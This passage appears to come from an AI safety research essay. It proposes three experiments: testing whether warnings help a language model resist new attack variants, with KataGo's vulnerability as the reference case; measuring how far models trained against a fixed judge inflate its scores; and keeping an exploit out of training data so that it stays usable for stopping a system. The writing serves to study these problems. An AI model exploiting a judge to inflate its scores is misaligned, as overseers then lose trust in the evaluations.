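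To test whether advice helps, researchers could give people and a language model the same short warning about an attack, then train new versions of the attack against the warned model. If the model handled the new versions as well as people did, KataGo's vulnerability would be weak evidence that systems that understand language are vulnerable too.

To test the argument about judges, researchers need tasks with correct answers that they can check but that neither model can see during training. They could train models of several sizes against a fixed judge and measure how far the judge's scores rise above the true ones. They should repeat this with larger judges, because the gap might shrink if judges improve faster than the models learn to exploit them.

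To test whether a weakness could be used to stop a system, researchers could find an exploit, keep it out of the training data and continue training as usual. After each update, they could check whether the exploit still works and whether the system fails safely when they use it.
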